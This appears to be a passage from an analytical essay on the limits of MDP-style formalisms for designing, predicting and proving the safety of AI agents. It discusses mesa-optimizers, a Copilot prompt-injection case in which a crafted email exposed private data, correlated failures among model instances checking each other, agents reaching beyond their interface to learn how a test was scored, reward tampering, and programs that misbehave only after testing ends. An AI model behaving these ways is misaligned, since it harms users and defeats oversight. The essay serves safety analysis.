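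But that doesn't rule out a useful theory. Biologists can't calculate a wolf's fitness from its anatomy, yet population genetics has precise results about how a gene spreads if it gives its carriers a certain advantage. Bounded optimality similarly defines the best program for a machine without telling anyone how to write it. Ngo's own view may have changed. A comment in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, apparently by him, calls the principles of agency "scale-free", so evidence from economics and politics can help make AI safe. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that agency has no general principles, though general principles needn't be exact.

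Demski and Garrabrant make a more modest case for theory than their critics sometimes assume. In *Embedded Agency* they write that they don't imagine a future AI system failing because it is "bad at counterfactuals", and they don't expect anyone to write one in formal logic. They compare their work to science rather than engineering. Their concern is that developers will build very capable systems using concepts that stop making sense once the agent is part of the world, and they doubt that developers will sort out the confusion along the way. (They do note that evolution produced human brains by brute force, without understanding any of this.)

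Almost no evidence could count against this argument, because its proponents can blame an AI system's failure on the concepts and attribute its success to the developers' luck. The gaps are easier to judge with a particular use of the model in mind.

### Designing algorithms

A designer can work with false assumptions because most of them lead to visibly poor results. If an agent drinks the whisky in training, the designer sees its score and tries another algorithm. The omissions that have affected language-model agents so far are mostly limited memory and limited time, and engineers have practical remedies for both.

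The formalism may still misdirect a designer's attention. MiniMax describes the harness as part of the environment, which makes it sound like a given. But engineers write the harness, and a badly designed one can ruin the work of a good language model.

A more serious gap appears when agents help to build their successors. MiniMax reports that M2.7 edits its own harness and diagnoses failed training runs. By the company's definition, editing the harness only changes the environment. Repairing a training run can change the next version of the policy, and an MDP cannot represent that change as a result of the current policy's actions. Because the policy stays fixed during an episode, the training algorithm won't reward the agent for a better successor or penalize it for a worse one unless someone includes the successor's quality in the reward.

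### Predicting what a system will do

A trained agent may not keep pursuing the reward it was trained on, even if that reward was right. Training searches through many possible programs and may find one with a goal of its own, which *Embedded Agency* calls a *mesa-optimizer*. For example, training to make pizza might produce a program whose goal is to knead dough, which works just as well until someone supplies ready-made bases. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. An MDP describes a policy only by its responses, so two programs that respond identically throughout training look the same, even if they would act differently later.

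Predicting an agent's behaviour from the goal that someone gave it is also risky. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, through which a specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking on anything. The loop can represent this attack, because an email is an ordinary observation and a history-based policy can respond to it in any way. But anyone who expected the agent to keep serving its user would have been wrong, because the language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

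Predictions become harder when there are several agents. Qi and colleagues write that an MDP no longer suffices and recommend a *Markov game*, in which each agent has its own actions and rewards. This is enough to calculate what a given set of policies will do. To predict what would happen if one agent behaved differently, the usual analysis changes that agent's policy and keeps the others fixed. This can be misleading when, for example, a company runs a thousand instances of one language model, because retraining the model changes all of them together.

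Copies also make poor checks on each other. Suppose a language model overlooks 10% of dangerous commands, and a second instance reviews everything the first one approves. If their errors were independent, 1% of dangerous commands would get past both. If they overlook the same commands, the figure stays at 10%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, since the instances see different text and their responses are partly random.

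In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators reported that agents had acted on systems beyond their assigned interface, in one case apparently to find out how a test was scored. A POMDP can still describe everything these agents did, because they sent out text and received replies, provided that its hidden state includes every computer they could reach. The designers' mistake was to assume too small an environment. The reports also don't establish that a theory of embedded agency would have prevented the incidents, and stricter isolation might have been enough.

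The formalism does make one part of this mistake easy, though, because it keeps the reward function out of the state. If the agent can reach the computer that calculates the score, the scoring program belongs in the state, and the earlier analysis of reward tampering applies.

### Proving that a system is safe

False assumptions cause the most harm here. A theorem about MDPs applies only to systems that meet its conditions. A system that stops meeting them loses the theorem's guarantee, but its score won't drop, so people may not notice.

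Suppose engineers prove that an agent can never delete a customer's files, because none of its tools deletes anything. The proof assumes a fixed set of actions. If the agent can edit its harness, as M2.7 can, it may add a tool that deletes files. The engineers can repair the proof by making the harness part of the state, but then it has to cover every harness the agent could write. The other assumptions can fail too. A proof that the agent has no reason to cheat may assume that the reward arrives intact, and a proof that customers will be better off may assume that they don't change their behaviour once they know how the agent works.

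Definitions survive better than proofs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, want to distinguish a catastrophe from a merely disappointing result. They start with an MDP and add one more set of transition probabilities, $P_\emptyset$, for how the world develops if nobody deploys an agent. An ordinary MDP leaves this out, because in every state some agent takes an action. They then define two reference values:

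- *baseline value* is what the designer can expect if the world follows $P_\emptyset$;
- *orthogonal value* is what the designer can expect from a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, for example one that picks each state at random.

The baseline value is usually much higher than the orthogonal value, because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves. Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that breaks a vase might lower the value to 99.9, which is harmful but not catastrophic. An agent that lowers it to 20 has undone most of what people had achieved. Marklund and colleagues prefer this scale to one that runs down to the worst possible outcome, because they are concerned about agents that cause a disaster as a side effect, much as people harm animals when they clear a rainforest.

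Like any MDP, their setup can't represent people who respond to an agent's reputation. But neither reference value depends on how the agent works. The transition probabilities could depend on the agent's policy, as in performative reinforcement learning, without changing the definition of a catastrophe, though a theorem that used the original probabilities would need a new proof.

Testing can replace some proofs, but *Embedded Agency* illustrates its limits with a program that must output 1 forever, where a single 0 is a disaster. Someone who can't understand the code can only run it and watch. Among $n$-bit programs that eventually output a 0, the longest wait for the first 0 grows faster with $n$ than any computable function. To be certain that an arbitrary $n$-bit program is safe, the tester would have to watch for at least that long.

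No real system has to run for nearly that long, so testing can still be useful even though it can't provide certainty. The practical danger is a program that waits to misbehave until it sees a sign that the test is over. Developers can stage fake deployments during training to catch such a program. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to work poorly, because training reduces the average number of errors, and the program makes its one error where it does the most damage.
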